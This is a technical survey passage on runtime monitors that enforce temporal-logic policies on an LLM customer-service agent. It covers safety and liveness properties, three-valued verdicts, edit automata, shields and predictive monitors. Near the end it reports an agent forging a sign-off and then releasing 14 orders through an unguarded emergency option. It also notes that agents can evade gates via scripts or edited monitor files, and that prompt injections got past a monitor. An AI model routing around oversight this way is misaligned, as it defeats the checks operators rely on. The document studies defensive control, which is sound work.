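The difference between R1 and R4 matters for monitoring. An agent that looks up an order too early has permanently violated R1, whereas one that has not yet told the customer about a refund can still satisfy R4. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalized this distinction. It treats a property P as a set of infinite executions and extends an execution that stops by repeating its final state forever. The same definitions work with finite traces for conversations.

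- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a prefix that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every prefix, whatever has happened in it, has some continuation that puts the whole trace in P.

R1 is a safety property because any trace that breaks it has a prefix ending in a lookup with no identification before it, and no continuation can undo the violation. R2 is also a safety property, since one refund to the wrong card irreversibly violates it. Both readings of R3 are safety properties too, with or without variables. In each case, the violation occurs at a specific step, when the agent makes a prohibited call.

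R4 is a liveness property because the trace can always continue with a message to the customer, however many refunds the agent has made without sending one. A conversation that ends without that message violates R4, but a monitor cannot detect the violation before the conversation ends.

Some rules are neither safety nor liveness properties. If R1 used strong "until", it would combine the safety property "no lookup before identification" with the liveness property "the agent eventually identifies the customer". Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be split this way. Given a property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every execution except those in S but not in P. The executions in both S and L are then exactly those in P. L is a liveness property, because if some prefix had no continuation in L, all its continuations would be in S but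 not in P. Removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P, which is impossible. A monitor can therefore check the safety part of a mixed rule at each step, even though it must wait to judge the liveness part.

A deadline changes the class of R4. Consider

`always, for every order o: refund(o) implies eventually within 10 minutes told(o)`

Once ten minutes have passed without a message, no continuation can satisfy the formula, so every violation now shows in a finite prefix, which makes R4 with a deadline a safety property. MFOTL monitors can handle such rules. The method in *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) already allowed future operators as long as they had a time bound.

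If the deadline is counted in steps, it may never arrive. Suppose the agent has five steps to tell the customer and the conversation stops after two. The monitor again can't reach a verdict, because the agent could still have met the deadline. A limit in minutes avoids this because time continues after the last message, provided that something keeps sending the monitor the time. AgentLTL has a predicate for step limits, WithinSteps, which Elkoussy and Perez enforce while the agent runs, whereas they leave pure "eventually" rules until the run is over. As they define it, WithinSteps measures only from the first call of the first tool, so the shop's agent would have a deadline for its first refund and none for the others.

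The deadline also changes the policy. R4 does not mention ten minutes, so an agent that tells the customer after eleven minutes still follows the rule as the shop's owner wrote it. The limit lets a monitor check the rule sooner, but whoever adds it has to ask the owner whether it is acceptable.

R5, "be reasonable about late returns", has no formula here. Writing it as `always (late_return implies reasonable)` would move the whole rule into the proposition *reasonable*, and temporal logic provides no way to determine when that proposition is true. "Accept returns up to 14 days late" could be written as a meaningful formula, but it would be a different rule from the one the owner wrote.

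## What a monitor can decide before the run ends

The formulas for R1 to R4 are each true or false of a complete conversation, but a monitor has only a prefix, the part that has happened so far. The third premise, that the monitor can recognise a violation in time, therefore depends on how much a prefix determines about the complete conversation.

### Three verdicts

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give a monitor three possible verdicts on a formula after a given prefix:

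- Violated: no continuation of the prefix satisfies the formula.
- Satisfied: every continuation satisfies it.
- Undecided: some continuations satisfy it and others don't.

*Monitoring of real-time properties* first proposed this semantics, called LTL3, in 2006. It uses ordinary LTL formulas and treats every continuation as infinite, as if no conversation ever ended. Later events cannot change a verdict of "violated" or "satisfied".

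They argue for a third verdict with a rule that resembles R1, which is that no thread (a strand of the program that runs in parallel) may start until initialisation has finished. A C++ program sets up some of its objects before its main part begins, in an order the language does not specify, so a thread may start before the resources it needs exist. Until a thread starts or initialisation finishes, "false" would be a false alarm, and "true" would suggest that the danger had passed.

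For the shop's rules, the possible verdicts are as follows.

| Rule | Becomes violated when | Becomes satisfied when |
|---|---|---|
| R1, simple form | the agent looks up an order before identifying the customer | the agent identifies the customer first |
| R2 | a refund goes anywhere except the original payment method or a gift card | never |
| R3, fresh approval | a refund has no approval of its own | never |
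| R4 | never | never |

R2 and R3 never become satisfied because the agent could always break them with its next refund. A gate that can only allow or block calls has to allow the call whether a rule is "satisfied" or "undecided". Ferrando (2026) points out in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that "not violated so far" from such a gate doesn't mean the rule holds.

LTL3 also requires the earliest possible verdict, which can come before anything has visibly gone wrong. Suppose the shop adds a rule that the agent must not message a customer after closing the ticket. The agent then makes a refund and closes the ticket without telling the customer. R4 alone is undecided because a message could still follow, and the new rule alone is undecided because none has yet. No continuation can satisfy both, so a monitor for the two rules joined by "and" reports a violation as soon as the ticket closes, while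 two separate monitors are still undecided at that point.

### From a formula to a state machine

Bauer and colleagues build the monitor in five steps.

1. Build a Büchi automaton for the formula and another for its negation. A Büchi automaton is a diagram of states joined by arrows, in which each event moves it along an arrow. It may offer several arrows for the same event. It accepts an infinite trace if some path for that trace visits a marked state infinitely often.
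2. For each state, test whether the automaton would accept any infinite trace that started there.
3. Treat each automaton as a reader of prefixes, which accepts a prefix if it can reach a state that passed the test. The formula's automaton now accepts the prefixes that some continuation can still bring to satisfy the formula. The negation's automaton accepts those that some continuation can still bring to violate it.
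4. Make both automata deterministic, so that each event has exactly one arrow. Each new state stands for the set of old states that the automaton could be in.
5. Run the two side by side, as a single machine called their product, and merge states that behave alike. The verdict is "violated" if the formula's automaton rejects the prefix, "satisfied" if the negation's automaton rejects it, and "undecided" if both accept.

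For R1, the formula's automaton stays in its initial state until the agent identifies the customer, and then accepts any continuation. If a lookup comes first, the automaton has no transition for it and rejects. The negation's automaton accepts any continuation after an early lookup and rejects if the identification comes first. The product of the two automata has three states.

| State | Verdict | After *identified* | After *lookup* | After any other event |
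|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | undecided | Cleared | Broken | Waiting |
| Cleared | satisfied | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
| Broken | violated | Broken | Broken | Broken |

R1 with strong "until", which also requires the agent to identify the customer eventually, produces exactly the same machine. The two versions differ only on an endless conversation in which neither event happens, a difference that a monitor cannot detect from any finite prefix. A tutorial for Spot, a software library for temporal logic and automata, gives a similar example of a rule that a light must stay red after a button press until it turns green. The monitor never reports a violation if the light stays red forever, so it checks a weaker rule than the formula states.

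For a formula of length n, these machines can have on the order of 2^(2^n) states, because the first step can produce an automaton of exponential size and the fourth can cause a second exponential increase. Some formulas do need a doubly exponential number of states. However, Bauer and colleagues tried 97 formulas from a well-known collection of real specifications, and for the 54 whose monitors could ever reach a verdict, the number of states was about the same as the length of the formula. A program can also skip the fourth step and, as it runs, keep track of the set of states the automaton could be in.

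### Rewriting the rule after each event

A monitor can keep the formula and rewrite it after each event into what the rest of the trace must satisfy, instead of building a machine in advance. Alamdari and colleagues use this technique, called formula progression, in TRAC, their monitor for LLM agents. Its main rules follow.

| Formula | What it becomes after the current step |
|---|---|
| proposition p | true if p is true at this step, otherwise false |
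| next φ | φ |
| always φ | (φ rewritten) and always φ |
| eventually φ | (φ rewritten) or eventually φ |
| φ until ψ | (ψ rewritten) or ((φ rewritten) and (φ until ψ)) |

Take R1 in its forward-looking form:

`((not lookup) until identified) or always (not lookup)`

If the conversation opens with a greeting, *identified* and *lookup* are both false. The "until" part becomes "false or (true and itself)", and the "always" part becomes "true and itself". Both simplify to what they were before, so the formula is unchanged and the verdict is "undecided".

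If the agent then identifies the customer, the "until" part becomes true, and so does the whole formula. If the agent looks up an order instead, the "until" part becomes "false or (false and itself)", which is false. The "always" part also becomes false, so the whole formula is false and the verdict is "violated".

The remaining formula is readable. After a refund, R4 becomes "eventually told, and R4", so TRAC can remind the agent in its prompt that it still has to message the customer. An operator can also add a rule during a run without rebuilding anything.

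Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's final verdicts are correct if the labelling function makes no mistakes. But progression can miss a violation that the automaton construction would find. In the closed-ticket example, the remaining formula includes "eventually told" and "always (not told)". No trace satisfies both, yet the rewriting rules don't reduce them to "false", so the verdict stays "undecided". Alamdari and colleagues cite an argument that such cases rarely occur in real specifications, but the closed-ticket example suggests that two sensible rules can produce such a case. Separately testing whether any trace could satisfy the remaining formula would catch it, but would take more computation.

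Another difficulty is that a final verdict never changes, so once R1 is false, the monitor can't report a second early lookup. One variant of TRAC therefore restores the original formula after each final verdict, including "satisfied". With the shop's propositions, this reset would cause a false violation. When the agent identifies Rossi, R1 becomes true and the monitor restores it. The next lookup then counts as a violation because *identified* was true only at the earlier step. A labelling function that kept *identified* true for the rest of the conversation would avoid this. Ferrando warns more generally that a reset can erase an approval or a withdrawal that still matters.

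### Checking R3 with one bit

Havelund and Rosu have a simpler method for rules about the past. The value of a past operator depends only on the current event and on values from one step earlier. "φ since ψ" is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and "φ since ψ" was true one step ago. The monitor computes one bit for each part of the formula, starting with the smallest parts, and keeps the results for the next step.

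The fresh-approval reading of R3 requires this at every step:

`refund implies previously ((not refund) since approved)`

The table runs it on a conversation with one approval and two refunds.

| Step | Event | *approved* | not *refund* | "since" part | "previously" part | Whole rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | identified | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | lookup | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | approved | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
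| 4 | refund | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | refund | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At step 4, the "previously" part copies the 1 that the "since" part had at step 3, so the refund is allowed. The refund sets the "since" part to 0. At step 5, the "previously" part copies that 0, the whole rule becomes 0, and the monitor reports a violation. If the customer approved another refund at step 6 and the agent made it at step 7, the rule's bit would be 1 again, so this method needs no reset.

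The work per event depends on the length of the formula, not the length of the conversation. Havelund and Rosu first store two bits for every part of the formula, then reduce this to one bit for each temporal operator. R3 needs only one bit in total, because "since" and "previously" both use the same earlier value. An approval sets the bit to 1 and a refund sets it to 0.

The version of R3 with order numbers and amounts needs such a bit for every order and amount the customer has approved, so its memory grows with the conversation, but it still only has to evaluate what has already happened. Verdicts about every possible continuation are much harder to reach once formulas do arithmetic on data. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (2022) reports that monitoring such formulas is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can give the right verdict in every case, but it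 identifies classes of formulas for which one can.

### Rules that never get a verdict

On a run with no end, the monitor can never reach a verdict on R4. After any prefix, the agent might send a message after every refund, which would satisfy R4, or it might make one more refund and never send another message, which would violate it. Every prefix is therefore undecided, so the monitor for R4 has only one state.

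Bauer and colleagues call a prefix good if it settles that the formula is satisfied, bad if it settles that the formula is violated, and ugly if no continuation can make it good or bad. Following a definition by Pnueli and Zaks, they count a formula as monitorable if it has no ugly prefix. R4 is not monitorable under this definition, because even the empty prefix is ugly.

Of the 97 formulas they tried, 43 had single-state monitors like this. Engineers had written many formulas of this kind for model checking, which can reason about infinite runs, so the share among company policies may be quite different. Still, the result shows that competent people write rules a monitor can't judge, either because they don't notice or because they don't need to care.

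A formula can be monitorable even if some of its violations never show in a finite prefix. R2 and R4 joined by "and" make a monitorable formula, because the agent could always refund to a wrong card and settle the verdict. But if the agent refunds correctly and never tells the customer, the monitor stays undecided forever, just as it did for R4 alone. Bauer and colleagues use an abstract formula of the same kind to correct the popular belief that monitoring works only for safety properties. A shop that wants to catch every violation, though, needs a stricter test, which is that each rule must be a safety property on its own.

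In 2007, Bauer and colleagues also proposed a semantics with four verdicts, which splits "undecided" into "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated" according to whether the rule would hold if the trace stopped now. R4 is presumably violated while a refund is unannounced and presumably satisfied once the agent has sent the message. A supervisor could use this to see which customers are still waiting, but either verdict can change with the next event.

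### Endings and deadlines

If the conversation ends, the monitor can reach a verdict on R4. It needs two states, one in which the agent still has to send the customer a message and one in which it doesn't, and its state at the end determines the verdict. But someone has to define when a conversation ends, because a customer who closes the chat window may come back the next day, and an agent that answers email for months has no obvious last step. The verdict also comes too late for the agent to correct a violation in that conversation.

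If the agent closes conversations with a tool call, the shop can restate R4 as "do not close a conversation while a refund is unannounced". This is a safety property that the monitor can check when the agent tries to close the conversation, but it doesn't help customers who leave before then.

A deadline also turns R4 into a safety property. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple countdown monitor for such rules. For R4 with a limit of K steps, the monitor would start a count at K when the agent makes a refund. Each further event without a message lowers the count by one, and a message cancels it. If an event without a message arrives when the count is at 0, the monitor moves permanently to a violation state. One count is enough for several refunds, because the oldest has the nearest deadline and a single message satisfies R4 for all of them.

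As printed, this countdown allows one step too many. With a limit of two steps, the sequence "refund, lookup, lookup" breaks the rule, but the count has just reached 0, so a message at the next step would still cancel the countdown. Wang and colleagues use the countdown for self-driving cars, which they check ten times a second, so the extra step lasts a tenth of a second. In a conversation, the extra step could be another tool call. Starting the count at K − 1 would fix the error.

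The meaning of a step limit also depends on which events the monitor receives. Ferrando gives the example of a rule that an approval may be at most six observations old. If someone filters out diagnostic events to shrink the monitor's input, six observations cover a longer part of the run, and an old approval can still satisfy the rule.

### Estimating a violation in advance

LTL3 treats every continuation as possible. A monitor with a model of the system can exclude some of them. If the shop's software blocks all refunds once a ticket is closed, a monitor whose model includes this restriction can report R3 as satisfied when the ticket closes. Ferrando's 2025 paper describes several methods that use such models to reach a verdict with less observation, including a formal semantics by Zhang, Leucker and Dong.

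Other predictive monitors estimate how likely a violation is. Wang and colleagues' ProbGuard collects traces of the agent's behavior and reduces each moment to a few yes-or-no facts. For a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes with the stove on, the facts are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. ProbGuard treats each combination of facts as a state and counts how often the agent moved from each state to each of the others. In their example, 31 of the 184 moves (about 17%) from "stove off, agent in kitchen" led to the stove being on.

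These frequencies define a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. ProbGuard adds one to the count of every move that is physically possible, so that a move missing from the traces doesn't get a probability of zero. It then uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If that probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

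Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old.

| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

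The strictest setting prevented nearly all the unsafe runs, but the agent completed only about one task in ten. In at least 87% of runs, it did nothing unsafe but didn't finish the task either. Warning the agent kept it far more useful, but about a third of the unsafe behaviour remained. A warning only works if the model follows it, and a model that has already broken a written rule may ignore a warning too.

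The driving tests, which used a simulator and a driving system without an LLM, show the same trade-off between early warnings and false alarms. ProbGuard gave some warning before every violation. The warning came up to 38.66 seconds ahead at a threshold of 0.7, but at that threshold ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe run. At 0.5 it raised one on 75% of safe runs. At 0.3 it raised no false alarms, but its average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across the seven scenarios and was under a second in three of them.

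Wang and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 traces. They calculate that estimating the probabilities to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would take between 530 and about 100,000 traces for the household tasks. Even with that many traces, the risk estimates could be wrong if the chain leaves out relevant facts. Agents sometimes give in to repeated complaints, for example, but if the shop's chain didn't record how often a customer had complained, it would assign the same risk to a first request and a fourth. The chain also stays fixed after training, so it could become inaccurate when the agent's model is updated.

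TRAC doesn't need a learned chain. Alamdari and colleagues sample several continuations from the agent's own model, run the monitor on each, and use the share that violate the rule to estimate the probability of a violation. In their experiments, which looked three steps ahead, at least one intervention reduced violations for each combination of model and simulated environment. However, the sampled continuations contain no new outside input. That may be acceptable for planning deliveries, but in the shop it would leave out the customer's next message, which may be what leads the agent to break the rule.

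The shop hardly needs prediction for R1 to R3, because each violation is a single tool call, and a monitor that sees proposed calls before they run can check each one. Prediction is more useful when refusing the last step would be too late to prevent the violation, as with a car that is already going too fast to stop.

### Sentences that need another decision

R1, R2 and R3 meet the third premise, as long as the monitor receives the right propositions. R4 doesn't meet it as written, and many ordinary policy sentences have the same form. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a rule that a valid invoice must eventually be paid. A company complies whether it pays at once or months later, so an unpaid invoice never proves a violation while the company is still running.

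Whoever compiles such a sentence has to change it, and the results depend on which change they choose. The shop's owner may not know that there is a choice. A deadline forbids some late messages that R4 allowed. A check at the end of the conversation accepts any message sent before then, even one five hours after the refund. A condition on closing the ticket likewise accepts any message sent before the ticket closes.

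The shop can also leave R4 unchanged and check it after each conversation ends. The original formula is then either true or false on the complete log, so the shop can count how often its agent failed to tell a customer.

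## Which violations a monitor can prevent

Suppose the shop's monitor reads a log that the payment system writes after each refund. If the agent refunds to the wrong card, the monitor correctly reports a violation of R2 at the first event that proves it, but the money has already gone. To prevent the violation, the monitor has to receive the call before it runs and be able to stop or change it. This requirement is the fourth premise, and R4 fails it for different reasons than it failed the third.

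### Monitors that can only halt

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied the simplest kind of enforcement, in which a monitor follows a program step by step and terminates it just before a step that would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. Schneider showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

1. The monitor observes a single run, so it has to judge that run on its own. This excludes rules that compare runs, such as "a customer's name must not affect the decision on a refund". Whether a refusal breaks that rule depends on what the agent would have done for someone with another name.
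2. The monitor has no information about the future. If a prefix would break the rule as a complete run, the monitor has to prohibit it, even if a later event could put things right, because the program might stop before that event. An enforceable rule therefore can't count any continuation of a bad prefix as compliant.
3. The monitor has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps, or it never rejects it at all.

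Together, these conditions mean that every run that violates the policy has a finite prefix that no continuation can make compliant. A policy that meets this requirement is, by definition, a safety property.

R1, R2 and R3 satisfy all three conditions, but R4 fails the second. A conversation that stops right after a refund breaks R4, so a halting monitor would have to block the refund. That would also block the compliant conversation in which the agent makes the refund and tells the customer.

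Schneider discusses a similar rule, that a seller must provide a service once the customer has paid. A monitor can block everything the seller tries to do except provide the service, but the seller can still do nothing. The shop's monitor could likewise block every action after a refund except the message to the customer, but if the agent did nothing, the customer would still not be informed.

Not every safety property is enforceable either. R4 with a ten-minute limit is a safety property, but stopping the agent doesn't stop the clock, and a halted agent is certain to miss the deadline. If the limit is five steps, halting the agent after four prevents a violation because the fifth step never happens, but the customer still hears nothing from the agent.

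Most monitors for LLM agents refuse a call and let the model propose another, rather than terminate the program. Schneider found that this option does not let a monitor enforce any additional rules.

### Soundness and transparency

A monitor that blocks all refunds enforces R2 and R3 perfectly and is useless. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, therefore judge a monitor by two requirements:

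- Soundness: whatever the program attempts, the trace that the monitor lets through obeys the rule.
- Transparency: if the program's own trace already obeys the rule, the monitor lets it through unchanged, or at least with the same meaning.

A monitor can be sound but not transparent by blocking all refunds, or the reverse by allowing everything. Ligatti and colleagues proved that, if transparency requires compliant traces to remain identical, halting monitors can meet both requirements for exactly those safety properties that a program can check and that the empty trace satisfies.

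Whether a monitor is transparent depends on the formula it enforces. A monitor for the fresh-approval version of R3 without order numbers is still fully transparent when it blocks the second of two approved refunds, even though the shop's owner would probably have allowed that refund.

### Holding actions back and adding new ones

*Edit Automata* (2003), an earlier report by the same three researchers, describes monitors with two more powers. An edit automaton can suppress an action, so that it never takes effect, and insert an action that the program didn't attempt. By combining these powers, it can hold actions back while falsely reporting to the program that they succeeded, then carry them out once the whole sequence satisfies the rule. For R4, this works as follows.

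| The agent attempts | The monitor carries out | Still held back |
|---|---|---|
| refund order 1 | nothing | refund |
| look up order 2 | nothing | refund, lookup |
| tell the customer about the refund | refund, lookup, message | nothing |

If the agent never writes the message, the refund never happens and R4 holds. If the agent does write it, the monitor carries out the agent's trace unchanged. The monitor is therefore sound and transparent for a liveness property, which no halting monitor can be. When every run ends, edit automata can enforce any rule that a program can check on a complete trace, as long as the empty trace satisfies it.

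Runs that never end are harder to handle. Ligatti and colleagues showed that this technique works on them for renewal properties, which are rules that an infinite trace satisfies exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do. R4 is a renewal property in its simple form, but not when it includes order numbers. Suppose an agent always refunds the next order before telling the customer about the previous refund. It eventually announces every refund, but after the first one there is always a refund still unannounced, so the monitor would hold back everything from then on even though the agent complies.

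Holding back the lookup in the table creates a more practical problem. The agent needs the result before it can continue, so the monitor would have to make one up. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of an email. A monitor can't pretend to have sent the email and then wait for the reply.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) rebuilds the theory for tool-using agents, using a gate that cannot hold a call and release it later. The gate must allow, block or replace each call before it runs. It can soundly and transparently enforce only the safety properties that its memory and inputs are sufficient to check. The paper's counterexample is the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation, which has the same form as R4. Blocking or replacing the payment would alter the compliant trace "pay, confirm", but if the gate allows the payment, the agent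 may never confirm.

This limit depends on the gate being unable to delay a payment. Ray attributes it to payments being irreversible, but an irreversible payment can still wait in a queue before it goes out. A shop could allow this delay by having its refund tool return "refund queued" and pay only after the agent has written its message. The software would then have to hold the message until the payment succeeds, because a failed payment would make the message false.

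The monitor could also write the message itself. If it did so after every refund, the customer would get two messages whenever the agent had already sent one, and the monitor would not be transparent. It can avoid this by waiting until the conversation ends and sending a message only if the agent hasn't. To do that, it must reliably recognise both the end of the conversation and the agent's own message.

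A monitor can't insert every action. Ligatti and colleagues mention actions that need a secret key the monitor doesn't have. In the shop, the customer's approval is another example, because a monitor can request it but can't supply it.

### Events the monitor doesn't control

Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, divide events into those that a monitor can prevent and those that it can only observe. They compare two rules, both safety properties:

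- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units.

A halting monitor can enforce a policy that forbids logins for a set time after a failure, because it can observe the failure and block logins until that time has passed. It can't enforce a policy that requires an action by a deadline, because the violation occurs when time runs out and the monitor can't stop the clock.

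This gives a more exact condition than Schneider's. Every violating trace must have a prefix that no continuation can repair and that ends in an event the monitor can prevent. Basin and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient if the empty trace satisfies the rule and a program can decide which prefixes are still repairable. They also show that a program can test whether an LTL formula is enforceable, given a list of the events the monitor controls. The test can be slow for large formulas (the problem is PSPACE-complete), but company rules tend to be short. A policy compiler could therefore warn the policy's author about an unenforceable rule before the agent starts work.

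For an agent, the list of events looks roughly like this.

| Event | Can the monitor prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The agent's tool call | Yes, until it runs |
| The agent's message | Yes, until the customer sees it |
| The customer's message | No |
| A tool's result | No |
| Time passing, or the customer leaving | No |

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*. For their monitor, ContrAgent, they assign statements about tool calls and their arguments to the agent, and statements about tool results, user input and permissions to the agent's environment. ContrAgent can hide a tool's result from the agent, but they point out that this does not undo what the tool did.

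The agent's messages are a borderline case. Many chat services display text while the model is still generating it. If a monitor needs the whole message to reach a verdict, the customer may read a violation before the monitor can block it. To prevent this, the shop would have to delay each message until the check is complete.

### Enforcing the shop's rules

| Rule | By blocking | By inserting or changing an action | By refusing to close the conversation |
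|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Yes, by blocking early lookups | Not needed | No |
| R2 | Yes, by blocking the refund | Yes, by changing where the refund goes | No |
| R3 | Yes, by blocking the refund | Only the question, not the customer's answer | No |
| R4 | No | Yes, by sending the message | Yes, unless the customer leaves first |

Changing an action to satisfy one rule can break another. Suppose Rossi agrees to a $20 refund to his PayPal account, but he paid by credit card. The monitor could satisfy R2 by redirecting the money to the card, but Rossi never agreed to that refund, so a version of R3 that records the destination would forbid it. Blocking the call and letting the agent ask Rossi again satisfies both rules.

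For R4, if the monitor blocks the closing call, the agent can either send the message or leave the conversation open. ContrAgent intervenes more mildly, reminding the agent of every outstanding obligation when the session ends and recording a failure if the agent still doesn't act. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) blocks calls that break a prohibition or lack a precondition, but judges outstanding obligations only when the run ends. It describes all its rules as safety properties, although "every A needs a later B" isn't one by the usual definition, and the system has to treat it differently.

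If the customer leaves first, the monitor can still send an email. Unlike a halting monitor, it can also enforce the ten-minute version of R4 by keeping its own clock and sending the message after nine minutes.

### Shields

The monitors described so far can wait or refuse, but a circuit that controls traffic lights has to produce an output at every instant. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) describes a monitor for such hardware, called a shield, that reads the circuit's inputs and outputs and immediately replaces any wrong output. The shield can't halt the circuit, delay an output, or add or remove a step. The shielded system must always obey the rules, and the shield may change an output only when necessary and as little as possible.

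Their example is a crossing between a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for a moment before green switches from one road to the other. Suppose the farm road has green and the faulty controller turns both lights green. The shield can correct this to "farm road green" or "both red", but it cannot determine which the controller should have produced, and that affects which outputs are legal next. So it keeps track of both possibilities until a later output rules one out.

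After an error, the shield may deviate from the controller for at most k consecutive steps. If another error occurs during those steps, the shield still enforces the rules but no longer limits the size of its changes. According to *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019), other researchers criticised this design for handling bursts of errors badly and built shields that minimise the deviation at each step. An agent that keeps retrying a forbidden call would produce such a burst.

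The smallest change to a tool call is hard to define. Bloem and colleagues measure deviation by a distance that grows with every changed output. Under a simple count of changed steps, cutting a refund from $200 to $20 and replacing the refund with a question to the customer are equally small changes. A shield for traffic lights can choose any legal output with little harm, but a shield that did this for refunds would determine how much money the customer gets.

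### Dead ends

A rule can become impossible to keep before anyone has broken it. Suppose the shop adds two rules:

- Prompt refunds: once the customer approves a refund, make it before doing anything else.
- Sign-off: get a supervisor's approval before refunding more than $100.

Rossi is owed $200. The agent asks whether he wants the refund, and he says yes. Making the refund now breaks the sign-off rule, while contacting the supervisor, writing to Rossi or closing the conversation breaks the prompt-refund rule. A gate can keep both rules by blocking all of these actions, but then the agent can't tell Rossi what has gone wrong.

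Bloem and colleagues avoid dead ends by treating the problem as a game. At each step the environment chooses an input and the shield chooses an output, and the shield loses if a rule is ever broken. The standard solution starts with all the states in which no rule is broken, and removes any state where some input leaves the shield with no output that leads to a remaining state. It repeats this until nothing changes. The shield can then stay within the remaining states forever.

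The same method works for Rossi's refund if we also count a state as lost when the agent can't act at all. Three states can occur before the supervisor signs off.

| State | Can the agent still avoid a dead end? |
|---|---|
| Rossi has approved the refund | No, because every action breaks a rule |
| The agent has asked Rossi | No, because he may say yes before the supervisor signs off |
| The agent hasn't asked yet | Yes, by getting the sign-off first |

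The shield therefore blocks the question until the supervisor has signed off, although asking breaks neither rule. A monitor that checks only whether the next action breaks a rule would allow the question. If Rossi's opening message, "please refund my $200", already counts as approval, the third state is also lost. No shield can help then, so the shop has to change one of its rules.

ContrAgent checks a set of rules for conflicts by testing whether any trace could satisfy them all. It would not report this dead end, because the sequence "sign-off, approval, refund" satisfies both rules. To find the problem, an analysis must take into account that Rossi decides when to say yes.

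*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) describes a supervisor that can refuse tool calls but not tool results, human decisions or incoming messages. The supervisor must be safe, and it must also be nonblocking, which means that some permitted sequence of events can always finish the run. Gu and Zhu applied their method to an agent that tests, scans and deploys software at a company where an incident can freeze all releases at any moment. If the supervisor cannot refuse any step after the rollout starts, a freeze may come too late to keep the release from going live. They found that a safe design needs a later step that the supervisor can still refuse, such as the second phase of a two-phase rollout. The shop could similarly split a refund into "prepare" and "pay", so that a customer who changes his mind between the two steps can still stop it.

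Gu and Zhu also found a problem with interfering as little as possible at each step. A refused agent usually tries again, and each attempt requires another model call, so a stricter supervisor can be less disruptive overall. In their example, the tests and the security scan can run in either order, but if the tests run first, the agent may ask to deploy before the scan. Requiring the scan first is worthwhile if the probability of such a request is above 43/60, or about 72%. The supervisor remains safe even if this probability is estimated wrongly, because the estimate can only add refusals.

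### Where the assumptions fail for agents

All these results assume that the monitor receives every relevant action. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the monitor recognises every way to send a message, including obscure ones. In τ-bench, a monitor for R2 that checks only returns would miss refunds made through cancellations and exchanges. If the agent can run code, it may also be able to call the payment service directly from a script. Li and colleagues state that their monitor cannot observe computation inside such a script. The agent must also be unable to edit the monitor's rules or memory, which is a concern if the monitor runs on a machine where the agent can change files.

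Some harm involves no tool call. Most of the prompt injections that ContrAgent missed in tests were of this kind, such as attacks that the agent carried out in its written answer. To prevent such attacks, a monitor would have to check the agent's messages before anyone reads them.

The theory also leaves out the drawbacks of inserting actions. An automatic message is a statement from the shop, and a customer may rely on it even if the bank later rejects the refund. Sending a request to a supervisor takes up an employee's time, and the supervisor may be unavailable.

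Blocking a call can also change the agent's later behavior. Transparency protects an agent whose whole trace complies, but it doesn't cover what the agent does after a refusal. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a gate, but after a first block, one ends safely and the other may attempt a new violation. Traces recorded without the gate are the same for both systems, so they can't show how often the gate will have to intervene. In Ray's experiments, where a language model judged the calls, some attacks succeeded only when the gate was present.

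A gate that covers every route would block the second violation as well. Partial coverage is riskier because the agent may look for an unguarded route. For example, after its forged sign-off failed, Gemma 4 26B released 14 orders through an emergency option.

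## Translating policy sentences into specifications

A small shop could pay an expert to write formulas for its five rules by hand, but a company with a 100-page handbook would probably use a language model. The model's formulas determine, for instance, whether one approval covers one refund or all of them. They are written before the agent talks to any customers, so a wrong choice affects every later conversation.

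R1 to R4 each have at least one reading that a formula can express, so they meet the first premise. But a monitor needs a single formula, and an automatic translator may choose the wrong reading or write a formula that matches no sensible reading.

### Monitors from plain English

Cohen and Peled (2024), in *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, gave an early demonstration that a language model could do the whole job. They had GPT-4 turn an English sentence into a working monitor in five steps:

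1. Replace each place or condition in the sentence with a variable. A rule that a robot must visit the repair station before it enters sleep mode becomes a rule about q1 and q2.
2. Translate the result into a formula that uses only past operators.
3. Break the formula into its parts and write one equation for each.
4. Write a Python program that updates every part after each event, using the values from one step earlier.
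5. Run the program on two traces that GPT-4 has also written, one that should satisfy the sentence and one that should violate it.

The second step gave the models the most trouble. Cohen and Peled tested it on 30 sentences.

| Model and help given | Correct formulas |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, operators explained | 3 of 30 |
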